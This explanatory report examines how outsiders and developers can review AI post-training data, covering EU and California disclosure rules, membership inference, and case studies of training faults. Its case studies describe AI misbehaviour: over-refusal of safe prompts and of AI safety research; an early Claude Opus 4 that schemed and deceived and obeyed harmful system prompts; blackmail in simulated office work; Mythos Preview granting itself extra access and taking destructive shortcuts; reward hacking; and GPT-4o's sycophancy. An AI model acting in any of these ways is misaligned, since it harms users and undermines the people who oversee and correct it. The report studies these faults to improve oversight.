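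Records can also reveal what the text hides. In the cat experiment, a reviewer would immediately see the trait in the teacher's prompt but could not find it by reading the numbers. That works because the researcher put the trait into the prompt. If the teacher had acquired the trait in its own training, as a specialist would, the record would show only an ordinary request for numbers and the name of a model, which the reviewer would then have to investigate. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that can identify a hidden trait even when the reviewer doesn't know in advance what to look for. But its experiments cover only one small model, and the method assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which a backdoor would not.

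## Who is able to see the data?

Some training data is hard to understand, and some is withheld. A list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for cats shows no sign of that preference, even to someone at the developer who has every file, though better methods may eventually help. The instructions that a company gives to the people who rank its model's answers are ordinary prose. A reviewer would only need permission to read them and could assess them in an afternoon, but few people outside the company get to see them.

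A reviewer's access depends mostly on who they are, and it differs greatly among the developer's staff, outside auditors, customers such as banks, and the public.

### The developer's staff, and the vendors they buy from

A developer's staff have by far the best access. They can open the tasks, graders and stored rollouts, and can ask the colleague who wrote a rubric what it was for. Even so, some developers have not known about all the models their own model depended on, and a growing share of the material comes from other companies.

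Scale AI sells training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the company's head of product for agents and RL environments said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. This is a rough estimate from someone who sells environments, but the increase is consistent with what NVIDIA and Microsoft report about their own training.

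ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes what such a vendor sells. A developer that wants its model to make better slides might buy a working imitation of PowerPoint for the model to practise in and a rubric for grading the results. The vendor may hire management consultants or designers to write the rubric. For coding tasks, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including the record of past bugs and how engineers fixed them. The model gets the code as it stood before each fix.

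This arrangement divides knowledge of the design between two companies. The vendor knows which experts it hired and what it asked them to look for, while the developer knows how often it used the environment and what its model learned there. Suppose the model's slides always have three bullet points. A reviewer at the developer could find the line in the rubric that rewards this, but perhaps only a consultant whose contract ended months ago knows why the line is there.

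Vendors also sell the same environment to several developers, because another copy costs them almost nothing. A mistake in one rubric could therefore affect models from competing companies, and none of them would see the whole pattern. Developers can pay for exclusivity, partly to keep their training methods confidential. According to ChinaTalk, this can cost up to four or five times the normal price, so a developer that has paid it has good reason not to show the environment to outsiders.

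If the developer doesn't have exclusive rights to an environment, a competitor may be able to buy it even though the developer's own customers cannot see it. An outside reviewer with enough money could perhaps buy it too. The reviewer could then properly inspect the environment and its rubric, but wouldn't learn which models had trained on them.

### What an auditor can demand

An auditor whom the developer appoints can see whatever the contract allows. For example, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it access to "relevant" training data. If OpenAI decides what is relevant, Apollo can examine the data it receives but can't draw a random sample from the rest.

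A regulator doesn't need the developer's consent. The EU's AI Act puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of supervising general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots and agents. The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them as requesting technical documentation, running evaluations, demanding corrective steps and issuing fines.

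Annex XI of the Act requires developers' technical documentation to describe the data's type and provenance, how they obtained, selected and filtered it, and how many data points it has. Developers must also explain their key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and state what the model is designed to optimise for. A bank's validator would want very similar information for a conceptual soundness review.

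The annex doesn't mention preference pairs or RL environments by name, but both are part of training, and a developer could hardly explain what its model is designed to optimise for without describing the rewards. The larger limitation is that the developer writes a description and keeps the data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the description is inadequate, the Office can demand further information under Article 91 of the Act and then evaluate the model under Article 92.

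The Office sent its first formal requests in late August. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August.) Some asked about safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The Office has therefore begun by asking for missing documents, and it is still unknown whether it has the staff or the inclination to question a reward formula.

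People inside the industry can also contact the Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others who work with a model's developer. An annotator who thought their instructions were dangerous could presumably use it, although they would have seen only a small part of the data.

### What a bank can obtain

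A bank that builds a system on another company's model is a "downstream provider" under the AI Act, and the developer must give it some documentation. Under Annex XII, this must describe the type and provenance of the training data and the methods used to curate it. The AI Office can also see the number of data points and the reasons behind the design, but the bank has no right to either. If the bank suspects the developer has broken these rules, it can complain to the Commission under Article 89.

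A bank that only gives its employees a finished chatbot is not a downstream provider, and it has to negotiate for anything beyond the public documents. American banks can't rely on the April guidance either, because it excludes generative AI.

Microsoft has tried to make its data a selling point for customers like these. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) calls the model's training data "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and argues that a developer who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand how it behaves.

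The technical report gives a customer plenty to examine, including the filters for software tasks, the reward formula and the number of problems in each subject. For pretraining, Microsoft AI lists broad kinds of source, such as web pages, books, academic papers, news and public code, and states that it used no open-source training datasets. But according to Kili Technology's *Data Story*, the report names every tool and no data providers. Kili sells data-labelling services, so it has a commercial interest in buyers caring about this, but a bank would still need those names to trace the data.

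Microsoft names one vendor in its launch announcement, Surge AI, whose raters compared the finished model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 tasks. This evaluation doesn't show who ranked the answers that Microsoft used in training.

In Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card*, from June 2026, the entry for a public data summary reads "The provider has not supplied this information." The first version of Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is dated 12 August, ten weeks after the model's release and the day Microsoft placed the model on the EU market. Microsoft's staff may well be able to trace the data, which would be useful to them and to any auditor they let in, but customers mostly have to trust that the data is traceable.

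### What developers must publish

The Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. This applies to models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Fines for not complying can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

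The summary has to cover all stages of training, and the Commission explicitly includes post-training, alignment and fine-tuning. However, developers don't have to separate the stages. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Nemotron 3 Ultra was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, so NVIDIA would tick the top box even if it had done no post-training.

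The rules on naming datasets also favour pretraining. Developers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that kind that they used. Suppose that half of NVIDIA's 20 trillion tokens came from public datasets. The threshold would then be

$$0.03 \times 10\ \text{trillion} = 300\ \text{billion tokens}$$

which is more than four times the length of the model's main SFT data. NVIDIA could have downloaded all of that SFT data as a single public dataset without having to name it. A general description would be enough.

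For datasets licensed commercially from rightsholders, developers only have to say that they have such licences and tick the kinds of content covered, such as text or images. They must name other private third-party datasets only if those datasets are publicly known. Otherwise, they must describe the content in general terms. For synthetic data, they must name any general-purpose model they used that is on the market, and describe any others, including their own. The synthetic data section is the most useful part of the form for reviewing post-training because it expressly covers distillation and AI feedback in RL, but it excludes models used only to clean or enrich data.

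Human preference data belongs under "other sources", which include datasets labeled by people the developer commissioned. The developer has to provide a narrative description, but it can be any length and doesn't have to include the labeling instructions. The form has no entry for RL environments. Their task texts probably count as training data, but it is much less clear that their graders do. The model's own rollouts seem to fall outside the synthetic data section, which covers training on the output of *another* model.

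The Commission chose this level of detail deliberately, because it designed the summary mainly to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, and wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". A design reviewer needs that information more than anything the summary contains, though a copyright holder can manage without it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which covers its current flagship, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data and lists "synthetic data, and human-generated text" alongside web content and source code. A reader can't tell from this how much of the synthetic or human text OpenAI used in post-training.

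### How well developers fill in the form

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. It breaks the form into 242 checks, such as whether a developer gives both a name and a contact address, and scores each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. Weighted averages of these scores produce one grade for transparency and another for usefulness.

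In January 2026 they could find only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also gave a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The document's section on synthetic and other data scored 9% for transparency and zero for usefulness.

Enforcement increased the number of public summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 in early August. By 2 December, the lab's online tracker of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Quality has improved less. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the one for Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and the one for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family has a B and a C+. The lab had not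 yet graded the summary for MAI-Thinking-1.

Its notes on GPT-5.5 record the graders' finding that the model OpenAI listed as a source of synthetic data was "not necessarily uniquely identifiable". The lab treated this as a minor fault. That may be fair from a copyright holder's point of view, but it might prevent someone from finding out what that model had learned.

The grades measure how well a developer answered the Commission's questions, most of which a design reviewer would not ask, so a developer can get a good grade even if its data is not open to review. In January, Bria AI, which makes image models, got an A for usefulness for a summary that said it had used only licensed data. The form requires very little information about licensed data.

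### California's law and the transparency index

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve items. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (given in general ranges), any cleaning of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

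Two of the points are more promising for a reviewer than anything in the EU form. Developers have to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which is a question about design. If a dataset has labels, they also have to describe the types of label, and a record of which answer a person preferred is arguably a label. But developers only have to disclose whether they used synthetic data, not why.

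In practice, California's AB 2013 has produced little detail about training data. Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level" and provides no mechanism for compliance. PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly and identified no particular datasets.

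The four sets of requirements compare as follows:

| Requirement | Who sees it | Post-training data | Human preference data | RL environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Covered as training data, with provenance, selection methods and counts | Not named, but covered as training data | Not named; developers must state what the model optimises for |
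| AI Act, downstream documentation | Companies building on the model | Covered as training data, with provenance and curation methods | Not named | Not named |
| AI Act, public summary | Everyone | Named, but combined with pretraining in the totals | Narrative description | Not named |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | Not named, but covered as training data | Types of label | Not named |

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, whether or not the law requires it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15.

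The fall was probably smaller than it looks. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones, including some on how companies acquire data. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the two averages come from different tests and different sets of companies. The 2025 scores also predate most of the EU summaries. Still, an average of 40 is low, and companies scored poorly on training data, which a design reviewer would need to know about.

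### Preference data without its instructions

Outsiders can learn a lot from post-training data when developers release it. *Fixing It in Post* compares two open SFT collections, Tülu 3's and Hugging Face's SmolTalk. The researchers labelled every example by task type and by the quality of the question and answer, then used the labels to build a combined dataset. It had 14% fewer examples than either original, yet models trained on it did as well or better on key benchmarks. Outsiders can't do this for most leading models, because the developers don't give access to their post-training datasets and share little about how they built them.

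Human preference data needs more explanation than SFT data, because an SFT example shows what the developer wanted the model to write, while a preference pair shows only that annotators preferred one answer to another. If they preferred the longer answer, they may have been following an instruction to reward thoroughness, which would be a policy that a reviewer could dispute. Or they may have been skimming and assumed that longer was better, which would be a flaw in how the data was collected.

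To tell these apart, a reviewer would need the annotators' instructions, including what to do when an answer was helpful but possibly harmful. It would also help to know who the annotators were, how often they agreed, and whether the instructions changed partway through.

Qwen3-32B wrote responses for Olmo 3's open preference pairs, so reviewers can use them to see how one developer made preference data with a model, but not how a company turns the opinions of hundreds of paid annotators into a reward.

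Instructions are short and easy to publish, but a developer may withhold them because they could embarrass it or reveal what it considers its advantage. A vendor may also have written them, in which case the developer might not have the right to release them.

### Testing a suspicion from outside

Someone with no access to the data can still test whether a model trained on a particular piece of text, using a method called membership inference. It works because models usually respond a little differently to text they trained on than to similar text they didn't, for instance by giving the training text a higher probability.

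One of the stronger methods, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses reference models for comparison. The tester trains some models with the example and some without it, and records a score, such as the probability each gives to the text. The tester then takes the score $s$ from the model under suspicion and calculates

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid \text{trained on the example})}{p(s\mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

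If $\Lambda$ is 8, that score is eight times as likely from a model that trained on the example as from one that didn't.

*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, adapts the method to preference data under the name LiRA-J. Its experiments on several datasets and model families show that preference training leaves detectable traces. The researchers were concerned about privacy, since feedback can contain personal details. Better protection for annotators would also make such tests less useful to an outside reviewer.

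A positive result for a single preference pair is weak evidence that the developer used it. As an invented example, suppose that a tester has 10,000 pairs, of which the developer used 100, and that the test flags half of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 50 pairs correctly and 99 wrongly, so about two thirds of the flagged pairs would be false positives. The test is much better at checking whether the developer used a whole dataset. If the developer had used all 10,000 pairs, the test would flag about 5,000 of them, compared with about 100 if the developer had used none.

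Strong versions of the test are also hard to run on a frontier model. The reference models should resemble the target, but an outsider can't afford to train several models like that and can't find out exactly how the developer trained the target. Many closed models also don't output the probabilities that the test needs.

Even a perfect test could only show whether the dataset included text that the tester already had. It couldn't reveal examples that nobody outside the developer had seen, how large the dataset was, or why the developer had chosen it. For RL, an outsider would usually have no rollouts to test, because only the developer could have kept a copy.

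## What have reviews of post-training data found and missed?

An outsider who has the data can do much more than test a suspicion. In 2022 Anthropic published the preference data behind one of its early assistants, and developers had trained more than 200 models on it by the time five researchers in Canada audited it. They believed their paper, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), was the first outside audit of any preference dataset.

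The dataset has two parts. For the "helpful" part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful of two responses, so the other became the preferred response. Anthropic did not define harm for the crowdworkers because it wanted varied examples.

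### What the crowdworkers preferred

Chehbouni and colleagues first read 400 conversations from the harmless part and sorted the preferred responses into three categories. They then drew a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations and labelled all 4,200 by hand:

| Category | Share | What the preferred response did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful |
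| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Avoided harm only by failing, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Did what the prompt asked or insulted a minority group, but less badly than the alternative |

If the labels are right, the shares in a random sample of this size should be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true ones, so roughly 37,000 of the 42,000 preferred responses were not what a developer would want an assistant to write. Only one researcher labelled each conversation, so there is no measure of how often researchers would have disagreed.

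A fault this common shows up in a small sample almost regardless of the dataset's size, so finding it did not require 4,200 labels. Ten random conversations would have contained about one acceptable response on average, which would have given anyone who read them in 2022 good reason to read more.

A reviewer can't tell how serious the 43.7% is without knowing how the developer plans to use the pairs. A reward model learns from the difference between two scores, so a mild insult that beats a vicious one can still teach it that milder is better. But if the developer also uses the preferred responses for SFT, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their own experiments, a model trained on them learns to write the mild insult.

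The crowdworkers' prompts also varied in seriousness. Some were about violent crime, while others were about whether time flows only forwards or what the model would write with alphabet soup. The data doesn't mark which prompts are more serious, so training gives them all equal weight.

The researchers found a further problem only when they counted 50 terms for groups of people across the dataset. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless part. A model might learn from this to treat a question that mentions Muslims as a provocation, even if no single conversation teaches that.

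To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They used the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version without any conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms. They then gave the models XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal excessive refusal. After training on the helpful part alone, no model refused more than 1.4% of either kind. The other two versions had these results:

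| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered data | Safe prompts refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 61% | 34% | 49% | 23% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 16% | 39% | 17% |
| OPT 2.7B | 63% | 26% | 59% | 21% |

Training on the full dataset made the models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. Some of these refusals may only have been confusion, because the researchers detected them by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A model that had learned to apologise for not understanding the question would also count as refusing. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the GPT-2 model trained on the full data, and in 0.1% of responses from the one trained on the helpful part.

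Refusal rates differed widely between groups. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Filtering reduced refusals for almost every term.

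The word counts are a plausible explanation for this, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Filtering also made the models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the change may have come from weaker safety training in general. Pythia's refusals of safe XSTest prompts didn't fall at all, and the models tested are small and old.

The audit came too late to affect how researchers understood the data. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's original work. Half of them mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe, although Anthropic had raised it as a possible limitation of its dataset. If crowdworkers had been choosing between better responses, the trade-off might have been smaller.

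### How Olmo 3 became less safe

Even a careful reader of this data could have mispredicted its effect on a newer model. Much the same data had taught GPT-2 to refuse more often. But in 2026, when researchers took a version of Olmo 3 that had already been through SFT and trained it with DPO on the harmless part, it became less safe. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, as they should be, but still much worse than what Olmo would have written by itself.

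The researchers mainly wanted to know how Olmo 3's own training changed its values. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at every stage of training with 43,960 questions, each of which required an implicit choice between two values from a set of 265. Claude Opus 4 wrote sample answers that ranged from strongly opposing each value to strongly favouring it, and an AI judge placed Olmo's answers on that scale. The researchers recorded which of the two values Olmo favoured more and used these results to calculate a score for each value, much as InstructGPT's reward model learned to score responses from comparisons between pairs.

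The pretrained model tended to comply with harmful requests, as expected of a model that only continues text. SFT made it safer, which the researchers attribute to safety examples in the SFT data. Values such as trauma responsiveness and age-appropriateness then fell during DPO, while others such as luxury and sexual freedom rose, and safety had little priority in the finished model. RL changed the values least.

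"Safe" here mostly means ready to refuse. Most of the values that fell were ones the sample answers expressed by refusing a request, so some of the change may have made Olmo more useful. But the researchers also found that after DPO the model had learned to validate a user's psychosis, which is clearly harmful.

They tried to trace that behaviour to its source by scoring each preference pair for its influence. The highest-scoring pair rewarded answering instead of refusing, which makes sense, and the lowest-scoring pair rewarded refusing. But the scores didn't show why pairs of the first kind had outweighed pairs of the second, and some pair will score highest for any behaviour. A developer can remove the top-scoring pairs and retrain, but would still not know what the model was learning from the dataset as a whole.

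The researchers therefore also tried to predict, from the data alone, which values would rise and which would fall. Their simple methods generally did better than chance, though the researchers considered the overall results inconclusive. Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests the lean towards certain values was spread throughout the data. A modest random sample should contain such a lean, though a human reader might not notice it.

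Ai2 had curated Olmo 3's preference data and released it publicly, but the loss of safety was discovered by testing the finished model and its earlier versions. Outsiders could run these tests only because Ai2 had also released a version of the model from each training stage, which let them see that DPO had reversed some of the safety gains from SFT.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI discovered a worse fault in GPT-4o only after releasing an update to ChatGPT's users in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

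OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

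An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose that the primary reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and that each of two new rewards favours the flattering one by 2 points. If OpenAI adds just one of them, with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer still wins:

$$0.8\times 1-0.2\times 2=+0.4$$

If it adds both with that weight, the flattering answer wins:

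$$0.6\times 1-0.4\times 2=-0.2$$

A reviewer would not have discovered this by reading the feedback records. A thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, and a user who approves of a flattering answer is giving an honest opinion. A list of the rewards and their weights, which might fit on one page, would have been more informative. On seeing the new reward, the reviewer should at least have asked whether people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. To predict the outcome, the reviewer would also have needed to measure how strongly each reward favoured agreement.

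Before launch, OpenAI's review consisted of tests on fixed sets of questions, conversations with expert testers, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. All of these examine the finished model, and OpenAI lists no review of the data or rewards. The episode is therefore evidence that behaviour tests, too, can miss a serious fault, not that data review failed.

Results from the fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Users in the trial seemed to like the model, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward had trained the model to get that kind of approval.

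Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. It also said it would refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. Most of these changes concern how OpenAI tests a model, and none adds a review of rewards before training starts.

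### Where the goblins came from

Another of OpenAI's rewards led its models to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit from November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of the model's verbal tics. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem very alarming, and its cause was still unknown.

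Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins, on average, as those from the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained creature words with rollouts from the same RL task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the rollouts with creature words higher. The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but its use of creature words grew at nearly the same relative rate without that instruction.

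OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favoured playful language, and some playful rollouts contained goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its rollouts then became SFT examples, which made the next model more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation showed the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

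The search shows that data is much easier to review when reviewers already suspect a specific problem. Once OpenAI knew the word, software could find every instance in a dataset of any size. Before that, a reader who saw one "little goblin" in an otherwise good answer would have had no reason to object. Reading the Nerdy personality's instructions wouldn't have helped either, since, as far as OpenAI has published them, they call for playful language and don't mention goblins.

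OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Staff noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them. A verbal tic does little harm, but a habit of overstating results could spread through the same loop and would be much harder to find because there is no single word to search for.

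### When the data differs from the plan

Anthropic found a gap in its fine-tuning data while investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4 would obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that a company using the model places at the start of each conversation. When the prompt cast it as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, one version would place orders for fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulated environment. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, its public account of the testing, that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts.

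Anthropic doubts this was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning. Anthropic found the omission before release, but only after testers had seen the behaviour. Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic believes the same tendency to follow harmful system prompts largely explains those results.

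Reading every example in the training set would not have revealed that Anthropic had left out a dataset it intended to use. Comparing a list of the intended datasets with a list of those actually used could have revealed the omission in minutes, without anyone reading an example, but an outside reviewer would have to ask for both lists.

Claude Opus 4 had another fault that post-training data could not explain. An early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods, an invented chicken company, as though it had played a part in the model's training. The company came from a scenario in Anthropic's published research on misaligned AI. About 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. Their format resembled the one Anthropic uses in later stages of training, which probably strengthened the effect.

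The record of what a model trained on can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the model had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A correction dated 24 November said that the training data had also included puzzles from the public test set. The scores came from a separate set the model had not seen, so the mistake probably did little damage. But a reviewer relying on the original card would have been wrong about the data and had no way to know.

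Reward code can also depart from the plan. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the error described earlier, which gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought, affected about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Which faults the data can show

Anthropic divides the possible sources of misconduct into those that leave signs in post-training data and those that do not. Misconduct should leave signs if training directly rewards it, as when a model learns to cheat on tests in RL and then cheats in real use, or if training rewards a milder fault that develops into a more serious one elsewhere.

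Three other kinds of misconduct may leave no trace in the post-training data. The first comes from pretraining, and later training fails to remove it. The second comes from a mixture of examples that are each harmless but together teach something nobody wanted. The third comes from data that a model deliberately made to look innocent, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely at present. Anthropic expects the first two kinds to be less severe because they are unlikely to produce a model that consistently and secretly pursues harmful aims.

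Anthropic's researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded blackmail in simulated office work and similar misconduct. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the pretrained model and that post-training did not discourage it enough. When it trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools.

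Claude also refused too often to help with AI safety research, because of a harmful mixture of training data. Anthropic found that an imbalance between its datasets on safe conduct for agents had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. It corrected the balance without adding any examples about AI safety research.

These last two faults seem less hidden than Anthropic's categories imply. A reviewer might have found them by counting how many of the alignment examples involved tools, or by checking whether prompts in one style nearly always led to a refusal, though not by reading one example at a time. Chehbouni and colleagues found the uneven use of identity terms by that kind of counting. But it is hard to think of the right thing to count before the model misbehaves.

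The main cases compare as follows:

| Fault | What revealed it first | What a reviewer might have found in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or useless responses preferred in Anthropic's public data | Reading a sample, after others had trained on it | The fault itself, within about ten examples |
| Olmo 3's loss of safety | Behaviour tests, after release | Perhaps a lean towards answering in the preference pairs |
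| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Use by the public | A reward based on users' approval, but not its combined effect |
| Goblins | Use by the public | Very little without knowing the word |
| Claude Opus 4's obedience to harmful system prompts | Behaviour tests, before release | A missing dataset |
| Claude Opus 4's references to Jones Foods | Behaviour tests, before release | Nothing in the post-training data |
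| Claude 4's misconduct as an agent | Behaviour tests | An absence of tool use in the alignment data |
| Faulty RL environments for Claude Mythos Preview | Review, before training | Numerous faults, though not all |

In six of the eight cases, the model's behaviour revealed the problem before any review of the data did. In the other two, a review found the problem first, but only the review of Mythos Preview's environments took place before any model had trained on the material. Anthropic does not say how many faults it fixed there and has not measured how effective that review was.

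The tally doesn't measure how often review succeeds, because developers write post-mortems about faults that got through but have little reason to report a bad dataset that someone spotted and deleted. Review may therefore prevent many more faults than these cases suggest. Most faults, whether caught or missed, may also go unreported, especially at companies that publish less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

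Reviewers can also find a sign of trouble without knowing what it means. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the model sometimes gave itself more access than it was supposed to have or took destructive shortcuts. Monitoring during training had already found loosely similar forms of reward hacking. Anthropic had been somewhat concerned, but the company could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work, and it deployed the model internally without realising how much risk the model posed.

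## Can machines do the reviewing?

A word search can cover 10 million examples, but somebody has to choose the word. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins once it suspected they were a problem, and Chehbouni and colleagues started from a list of 50 terms for groups of people. Newer tools need less guidance. A language model can read and grade every example, and other software can look for whatever distinguishes the responses annotators preferred from those they rejected. Some of these tools have found faults nobody had thought to look for, but in a large dataset even an accurate tool can raise hundreds of false alarms for each real fault.

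### Labelling every example

*Fixing It in Post*, the comparison of two open SFT collections described earlier, used models to label about two million examples. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered a fixed set of questions about each example: which of 12 kinds of task it was, how clear the request was, how hard it was, and how good the response was. A separate model checked for unsafe content. Labelling failed for fewer than 3% of examples, but in a collection of 1.1 million that could still be almost 33,000.

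The labels give an overview that would take a person many years to compile. More than 80% of the requests in both collections were labeled good or excellent, and about 10% poor or very poor. The safety model passed 97% of Tülu 3's 940,000 examples, which leaves about 28,000 for a reviewer to check. Some of those were presumably included to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

A high grade does not mean an example is useful. In a trial on a tenth of the data, models trained on only the examples with the best grades fell well behind at programming.

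In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) labelled five open preference datasets in a similar way and had a reward model score both responses in each pair. In four of the five, the reward model gave the higher score to the response recorded as preferred in only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers kept only the pairs where it did, then filtered them by quality and task, which left about 190,000. This mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the original datasets, yet models trained on it scored higher on average across 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

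The filtering evidently helped, but the reward model's disagreement is weak evidence that any single pair is faulty. InstructGPT's labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so a second person might have disputed as many pairs as the reward model did. A reviewer who treated every disagreement as a possible fault would have between 54,000 and 81,000 pairs to check in the largest of these datasets.

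### What preferred responses have in common

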